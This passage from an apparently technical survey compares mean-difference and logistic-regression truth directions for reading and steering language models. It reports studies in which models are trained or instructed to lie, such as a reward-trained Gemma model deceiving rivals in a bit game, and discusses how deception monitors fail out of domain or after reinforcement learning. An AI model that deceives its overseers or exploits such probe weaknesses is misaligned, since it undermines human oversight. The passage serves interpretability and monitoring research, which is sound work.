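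A classifier's direction can also steer a model when the classifier is trained on whether answers are correct, a looser notion than whether statements are true. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted penalised logistic regression to correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 9.1 percentage points lower under the strongest push along the probe's direction than under the strongest push against it. The same comparison gave a change of 0.8 points for random directions and 0.3 for perpendicular ones. Across six models, the effect of the probe's direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The penalty was ten times scikit-learn's default, which may have brought the probe closer to δ. Cho and colleagues didn't steer with the mean difference, so their results can't be used to rank the two methods.

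Cho and colleagues' transfer results show how severe confounding can be. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA one. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one raised the average on the first three to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models, but hardly helped the GPT-2 models. This extends the idea behind opposite statements, because different datasets have different confounds and pooling weakens each of them. Cho and colleagues did not test whether pooling also makes the direction steer better on new datasets.

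### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Results for other behaviours are mixed too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares three directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two, a mean difference and a logistic regression, use activations averaged over a text's tokens. The third is a logistic regression with attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token. The study scales the vectors by the same rule as Marks and Tegmark and adds them across five layers. It then asks the model whether a transcript contains the behaviour and computes an NIE from the probabilities of "YES" and "NO".

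For recognising high-stakes situations, the mean difference clearly had the largest effect. On conversations unlike the training data, at twice the standard strength, its NIE was 1.34, compared with 0.68 for attention pooling and 0.32 for plain logistic regression. The order was the same for deception. In role-playing scenarios, the effects were 0.35, 0.21 and 0.04. On a second deception test, all three were below 0.1 in size, and the effect of plain logistic regression was in the wrong direction.

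For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, attention pooling did best. On arithmetic claims its effect rose steadily to 0.77, while plain logistic regression stayed within 0.07 of zero. The mean difference was erratic, with an effect of −0.92 at the standard strength and a recovery at double strength. The best classifier for sycophancy was a mean difference fitted at the last token, which reversed the usual pattern, but the study never steered with that vector.

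*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* attributes the reversal partly to its data. A sycophantic reply and an honest one differ mainly in the last content word, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference. Dilution alone would shorten δ without changing its direction, but the dataset also has a confound, because all the sycophantic replies follow false claims, whereas 29% of the honest replies follow true ones. The earlier tokens, which get most of the weight in the average, can therefore differ between the classes depending on whether the user was right. Refitting the mean difference without the true claims, or steering with the last-token version, would show how much the confound matters.

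The ranking also depends on the measure. At the strength where the mean difference made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, it made the model's own replies far more sycophantic. Another language model, acting as judge, rated their sycophancy 9.4 out of 10, up from about 1. Their coherence was 4.2, down from 9.2 at half that strength. For high stakes, the mean difference had a large lead in the NIE on unfamiliar conversations but barely changed what the model wrote. The study also used the mean difference to choose the layers, which gives that method a slight advantage.

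### Predicting when a mean difference will steer

Steering with a mean difference is unreliable for many behaviours. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of assistants, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and matched answers that didn't. Steering tended to be more reliable when the differences for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions and when the training activations of the two classes separated well along the vector.

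Braun concludes that steering fails when one direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. If the pair differences point in many directions, their average may suit few individual cases. Checking whether they point in similar directions takes little extra work, because the researcher already has the activations.

However, neither check can detect a confound. If every true statement in a dataset were also more plausible than its false partner, the differences could agree closely and the classes separate well even though δ pointed partly along plausibility. Poor separation also doesn't rule out a causal effect. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the mean difference for truthfulness in Gemma-3-12B classified answers little better than chance but still steered the model.

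### Choosing between the methods

The choice depends on the training data and on what the direction is for:

| Situation | Direction to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, with matched pairs or opposites that balance the known confounds | Mean difference | Shared features cancel, and interference doesn't tilt it |
| Steering, with a labelled confound that the data don't balance | TTPD, or a similar regression on the confound's label | It estimates truth and the confound separately |
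| Steering, with a confound that varies widely within each class and that nobody can balance | A penalised classifier alongside the mean difference | The covariance correction discounts the confound |
| Steering, with the relevant difference confined to a few tokens | A mean difference fitted at those tokens, or attention pooling | Averaging over the whole text gives other tokens too much weight |
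| Detection on the same kind of text | Logistic regression or the Fisher discriminant | Both can cancel interference |
| Detection on new kinds of text | Whichever probe does best on a dataset left out of training | The covariance correction may not suit the new text |

Having few labels is another reason to start with class means. Cho and colleagues classified answers in Qwen2-7B by their distance to the two class means, in a low-dimensional subspace chosen using the labels. This was about as accurate as logistic regression with up to 100 labels, and slightly more accurate with 200 or more.

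When a confound accompanies truth in all the available data, no method in the table can reliably separate them. The remedy is to collect statements in which the two don't occur together, such as implausible truths and plausible falsehoods, and use them for both fitting and testing.

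## What accuracy and intervention each show about representation

Studies of truth probes report an accuracy, a steering effect or both, and often draw conclusions from them about what the model represents. On its own, high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses truth, a weak steering effect doesn't rule that out, and a strong steering effect doesn't show that the direction represents truth.

### What a perfect probe might be reading

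High accuracy shows that a linear function of the activations separates true statements from false ones in the tested data. That function might track another property that has the same labels in that data, as an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* illustrates.

In the experiment, a system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should give the secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two answers, so no letter always means 1. A logistic regression probe predicts the secret bit from the activation just before the answer. The secret bit and the answer the model should give always match on ally prompts and always differ on rival prompts, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be detecting either one.

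A Gemma-2-9B model trained on this game by reinforcement learning lied to rivals every time. At its last layer, the probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. The model still represented the true bit despite this low score, since a probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as much training data, but extra ally prompts alone could not have resolved the ambiguity.

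The ambiguity doesn't determine how a particular probe will behave. For one system prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained on ally prompts both labelled every held-out ally prompt correctly, but on the same rival prompts one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The probes differed only in whether their training prompts used that system prompt or a reference version of it.

The score of 1.000 is also ambiguous, because the system prompt states the bit and the probe might be decoding a copy of the input. In a second version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe could decode the stated bit by layer 4 but the inferred bit only after layer 16, which suggests that the model computes the inferred bit over successive layers. However, a direction trained on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 on the inferred bit in the reward-trained model.

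The reward-trained model must be using the bit in the original game, because otherwise it couldn't reliably give rivals the opposite bit. But the probe's accuracy can't show whether the model reads the bit along the probe's direction.

### Why reading and writing need different vectors

A weak effect from a logistic regression direction doesn't show that the model's output is independent of its representation of truth, because a vector that detects a feature well may work poorly when added to the model's activations. Earlier sections explained this by how a classifier suppresses noise. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from how a language model predicts its next word.

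The model turns the text so far into a vector λ, and it has one vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. It gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ). The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore

λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

This is a linear probe on λ whose weights are the difference between two word vectors. If the difference between "woman" and "man" points in the same direction as the differences for similar pairs, a single vector can serve as the probe for the male–female concept in any text.

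Adding a vector u to λ changes these log-odds by u·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). It can also change the log-odds of other pairs, such as "King" over "king". For u to change only the male–female concept, its dot product must be positive with that concept's reading vector and zero with the reading vector of every concept that can vary independently of it. The right vector to add therefore depends on the other concepts too.

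The two-coordinate example from earlier sections shows the difference. A change in truth moves activations along θ_t = (1, 0), and a change in the interfering feature f moves them along θ_f = (0.6, 0.8). The vector that reads truth and ignores f is (0.8, −0.6), and the one that reads f and ignores truth is (0, 1). These are the effects of a push of length one on the two readings:

| Push along | Change in truth reading | Change in f reading |
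|---|---|---|
| Truth's reading vector, (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Truth's displacement, θ_t = (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The reading vector has the larger effect on its own reading, but it also changes f.

Park, Choe and Veitch connect the two kinds of vector through what they call a causal inner product. It replaces the ordinary dot product u·v with u·Mv, where the matrix M makes the reading vectors of independent concepts orthogonal. Multiplying a concept's reading vector by M then gives the vector to add. In the example,

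M = [[2.125, 0.75], [0.75, 1]],

which turns (0.8, −0.6) into (1.25, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.75, 1). These lie along θ_t and θ_f.

The pattern formula of Haufe and colleagues also multiplies a filter by a matrix, the covariance of the activations. In this example, that covariance is proportional to M if truth and f vary equally and independently and there is no noise. Park, Choe and Veitch instead estimate M as the inverse of the covariance of the model's word vectors, so the estimate doesn't depend on which statements a researcher collected. They assume that knowing a random word's value for one concept barely helps predict its value for an independent one.

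LLaMA-2-7B's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding the converted male–female vector made "queen" the most likely word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In a similar test, the vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch". The weights define a function that turns activations into scores, whereas steering needs a change in the activation. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the weights to the average word vector under the model's current predictions, then finds the activation that produces this new average. They prove that dual steering changes the next-word distribution least among all the ways to reach a given probe score, as measured by KL divergence from the original.

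For a small step, dual steering amounts to adding a multiple of C⁻¹β to λ, where C is the covariance of the word vectors under the current predictions. Since C depends on the text, the best displacement for a fixed probe can vary between prompts. A single steering vector is then only an approximation, even if the probe is perfect.

Both papers study the vectors that directly produce the next word. Truth probes usually use activations from middle layers, which later layers then transform in ways that a single softmax can't describe. The general point still holds there, but the formulas for converting a probe into a displacement may not hold.

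### Is there one truth direction or two?

If a model represents truth linearly, truth is one feature with two vectors, a displacement and a reading vector. Marks and Tegmark use "truth direction" for the displacement, while some other papers use it for a probe's weights. Both uses are reasonable, but confusing the two vectors can make one feature look like two.

A small cosine between the vectors is weak evidence of separate features because the cosine depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose both vectors are (1, 1). Multiplying the second coordinate of λ by 10 and dividing the second coordinate of every word vector by 10 would leave all the model's predictions unchanged. The displacement would become (1, 10) and the reading vector (1, 0.1), so the angle between them would grow from 0° to 79°, while their dot product would still be 2. Park, Choe and Veitch make this point for any invertible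 linear change of coordinates.

The two vectors also need different rules for transfer from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on neutral text. A displacement δ in model A becomes Mδ in model B, where M is the map from A to B. A probe with weights w becomes Nᵀw, where N is the map from B to A, because applying the probe in B means estimating A's activation from B's and then taking the dot product with w.

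Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. The transferred mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 cases, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. Models may be more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the two shares measure different things. AUROC can also be much less sensitive than the steering effect to a change in the direction, as the Llama results for different penalties showed.

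Treating truth as one feature with two vectors is therefore a sensible starting point, but it doesn't show which vector the model's later layers use to read truth. Park, Choe and Veitch can get the reading vectors exactly from the model's output weights, but in the middle layers a researcher has to infer them from interventions.

### When a weak effect is informative

A failed intervention is better evidence that a model doesn't use a representation when several kinds of direction fail at steering strengths large enough to detect an effect. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows the risk of trying only one. It fitted a logistic regression probe to each of four kinds of conflict and steered with the average of their directions. The average reached a peak score of 0.530 on the paper's steering measure, and no single probe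 accounted for the gain. Averaging may have cancelled features specific to each conflict, much as pooling opposite statements does for truth directions.

Another direction, which the paper calls "IID mass-mean", reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Marks and Tegmark use a similar name for the covariance-corrected mean difference, so this was probably the Fisher discriminant rather than the plain mean difference. A researcher who tried only this direction might have concluded that the model doesn't use the feature.

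In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model would answer correctly, but none of seven ways of choosing an intervention consistently improved its answers, including the probe's weights, the mean difference and three trained adapters. Seven failed methods are better evidence than one failed probe, but the evaluations were small, with only 12 held-out tasks for one adapter. Correctness may also have been an unsuitable target, because a probe could predict it from the difficulty of a question, and making a question look easier wouldn't supply a missing fact.

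After ablation, the researcher also has to check that the information is gone, as in amnesic probing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* removed the direction of the probe trained on both allies and rivals, and the model's behaviour didn't change. However, a newly trained probe still recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000, which is possible under the LEACE theorem unless the removed direction is parallel to the mean difference. The unchanged behaviour is therefore no evidence that the model doesn't use the bit.

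### Which features the probe and the answer share

Researchers can also break a probe's direction into smaller features and test each group. *Decodability is Not Causality* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to approximate each activation h as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_kd_k.

The directions dᵢ are the same for every text, while the strengths fᵢ vary, and most are zero for any one text. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something recognisable. The autoencoder in this study has 16,384 features and reconstructs activations imperfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals.

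The study instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively. Its probe was t_G, the general truth direction from TTPD, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The study ranked the features by alignment with the probe and by sensitivity of the output. Alignment is |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction. Sensitivity is the average size of the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False) with respect to fᵢ.

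The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The study then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed. Subtracting 16 shared features changed 13% of answers, and subtracting 54 changed 27%. The figure was 6% for features found only near the top of the probe's ranking and 1% for random features. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case.

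The gap was smaller when the study ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the rest. In that test, removing 28 shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 probe-only features. Shared features still had the larger effect, but the 27% and 6% figures overstate the difference on new statements.

Another test compared groups of 16 features chosen in different ways:

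| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Main contributors to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest output sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The main contributors are features that are both aligned with the probe and strongly active. They were chosen without using the model's answers, yet removing them changed almost as many answers as removing the whole t_G direction, which changed 18.1%. Removing the features with the highest output sensitivity changed no more answers than removing those most aligned with the probe. The low overlap between the rankings is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use the information the probe detects. It mainly shows that the probe's largest weights are a poor guide to the features that matter,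 as Haufe and colleagues found for brain recordings.

This problem also arises outside logistic regression, because t_G is essentially a mean difference. A further problem with logistic regression is that its most heavily weighted features depend on the penalty. The top 30 features of the unpenalised probe and those of a strongly penalised one had a Jaccard index of 0.07, so only 7% of the features on either list were on both.

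Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a partial separation in Gemma-2-2B. They used transcoders, which break the output of the model's MLPs into sparse features, and traced which features raised a probe's score and which raised the probability of the next token. For truthfulness, the results were:

| Features removed | Probe score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|
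| None | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 29.8 | 25% |
| Next token only | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features changed no tokens. The separation is less clean for truthfulness, because most of the truth probe's score depended on features that also supported the next token. The next token needn't be a judgement about truth, though, so these results show that the probe shares features with text generation in general, but not that the model uses truth to answer questions.

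### What a strong effect shows

A strong steering effect, with suitable controls, shows that moving activations along a direction changes the model's answer. The direction may still represent something other than truth, as the large effect of Marks and Tegmark's likely-text direction suggests. Alternatively, steering may move activations outside their normal range.

*Decodability is Not Causality* gives an example of a consistent effect that has little to do with accuracy. Removing 16 shared features across 800 statements changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy under the deceptive instruction fell from 40% to 33%. The features influence which label the model chooses, but removing them doesn't make the model honest.

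*The Truth Was Never Gone* distinguishes more sharply between reading truth from a model's activations and influencing its answers. It compares steering with two probe directions, one trained on ally prompts and the other on both ally and rival prompts. At small doses, up to 8.6% of the median activation length, steering Gemma-2-9B with the mixed-trained direction had no effect that rose or fell consistently with dose. The reward-trained model gave rivals no truthful answers at any dose, but it gave none without steering either, so the test could only have detected an increase. A second model, which lied because it was instructed to, could have shown an increase or a decrease, but its rate of truthful answers stayed between 21.4% and 22.6%.

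Larger doses had some effect. These are the shares of rival prompts with a true bit of 1 that the instructed model answered truthfully at layer 32 when steered with the mixed-trained direction:

| Dose relative to median activation length | Truthful answers |
|---|---|
| −1.37 | 36.5% |
| 0 | 41.9% |
| +0.69 | 52.4% |
| +1.37 | 43.1% |

When the true bit was 0, the model gave no truthful answers at any of these doses, which is another floor effect. In the reward-trained model, even the largest doses produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000.

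The ally-trained direction moved the same rate in the instructed model between 16.1% and 92.9%. The direction that read the bit perfectly therefore had a weaker effect than the one that ranked rival prompts backwards. This difference depended on the layer. At layer 24, both directions completely controlled the answer at doses of 0.92 or more, so a direction that seems to have no effect at one layer or dose may have a large effect at another.

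The signs of these effects suggest that the push may act on the answer itself, after the model has decided whether to lie. A push towards 1 made a model that lies to rivals answer 1 more often. If the push had changed the bit that the model was trying to conceal, the model should have answered 0. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, and it points out that pushing every prompt the same way can't distinguish a representation of the bit from a bias towards one answer.

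The same ambiguity affects tests in which the model labels true statements "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark reduce it by adding their vectors at the end of the statement, before the prompt asks for a label. A stronger test would use examples that label true statements "FALSE" and false ones "TRUE". Adding a vector should then make the model answer "FALSE" if the vector makes it treat the statement as true, but not if the vector only makes the word "TRUE" more likely.

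### Detection without explanation

The strongest argument for logistic regression is that many users of truth probes don't need an explanation of how the model represents truth. A monitor that flags suspicious answers needs high accuracy on the texts it will be used on, but it never adds the probe's weights to an activation, so it doesn't matter whether doing so would steer the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) in which probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions detected strategic deception in held-out settings with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

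A direction's causal effect is neither necessary nor sufficient for good detection. The unpenalised probe that Emneby and colleagues fitted to a small transformer predicted well but had almost no causal effect, while the mean difference for truthfulness in Gemma-3-12B steered the model well but classified poorly.

A system can also use one direction to detect and another to intervene. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions from PopQA. Steering on every question raised abstention by 18–44 percentage points on wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2–5 points on wrong answers that they gave consistently. Sadeghi and Becker then steered only on questions that a probe had flagged. This preserved more of the correct answers, but only Qwen also kept enough of the gain in abstention to pass the test they had set in advance.

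Critics of this approach can reply that a probe reading a direction the model doesn't use may fail if that direction stops correlating with truth. If later layers ignore the direction, further training could change the activations along it and make the probe inaccurate without changing the model's answers.

There is good evidence that such correlations break. The ally-trained probe failed on rivals, and Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes failed on HaluEval. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found that the average AUC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that did not target the probes.

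The evidence is mixed on whether causally effective directions generalize better. In Bürger and colleagues' tests, the mean difference did better than logistic regression on role-playing lies but slightly worse on unfamiliar topics. The ally-trained direction had a larger causal effect than the mixed-trained one but, unlike the mixed-trained one, it failed on rivals. Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe also steered Qwen2-7B despite transferring poorly. A direction can be causally effective because it represents the model's answer. Such a direction will fail as a truth detector exactly when the model lies.

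A monitor still needs to be tested on data where truth and the likely alternatives have different labels, even if its direction has a large causal effect. The mixed-trained probe succeeded because its training data separated the bit from the expected answer, which required labelled examples of deception. Developers may have none for a model that nobody has caught lying. To test the critics' argument directly, researchers could fit a range of directions to the same data, measure each one's causal effect, and check whether that effect predicts accuracy when the correlation no longer holds.

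Claims about how the model works need evidence from interventions as well as from classification:

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Truth is linearly readable from these activations | Accuracy on held-out statements, well above a control with random model weights |
| The probe reads truth and not something that accompanies it | Accuracy on data where truth differs from plausibility, the expected answer and other likely alternatives |
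| The probe will detect falsehoods in a new setting | Accuracy in that setting with the probe's weights left unchanged |
| The direction influences the model's answer | An ordered effect over a range of doses, larger than for control directions, while the output stays coherent |
| The direction represents truth and not the answer | An effect that follows truth when the task reverses the relation between truth and the answer |
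| The model uses truth when it answers | A change in the answer when an intervention changes the represented truth value and leaves other features alone |
| The model does not use truth at this site | No change in the answer after an intervention that leaves truth unreadable even to nonlinear probes, in a test able to detect a change |
| Two directions represent different features | Different readings or effects on suitable test data; a small cosine is not enough |
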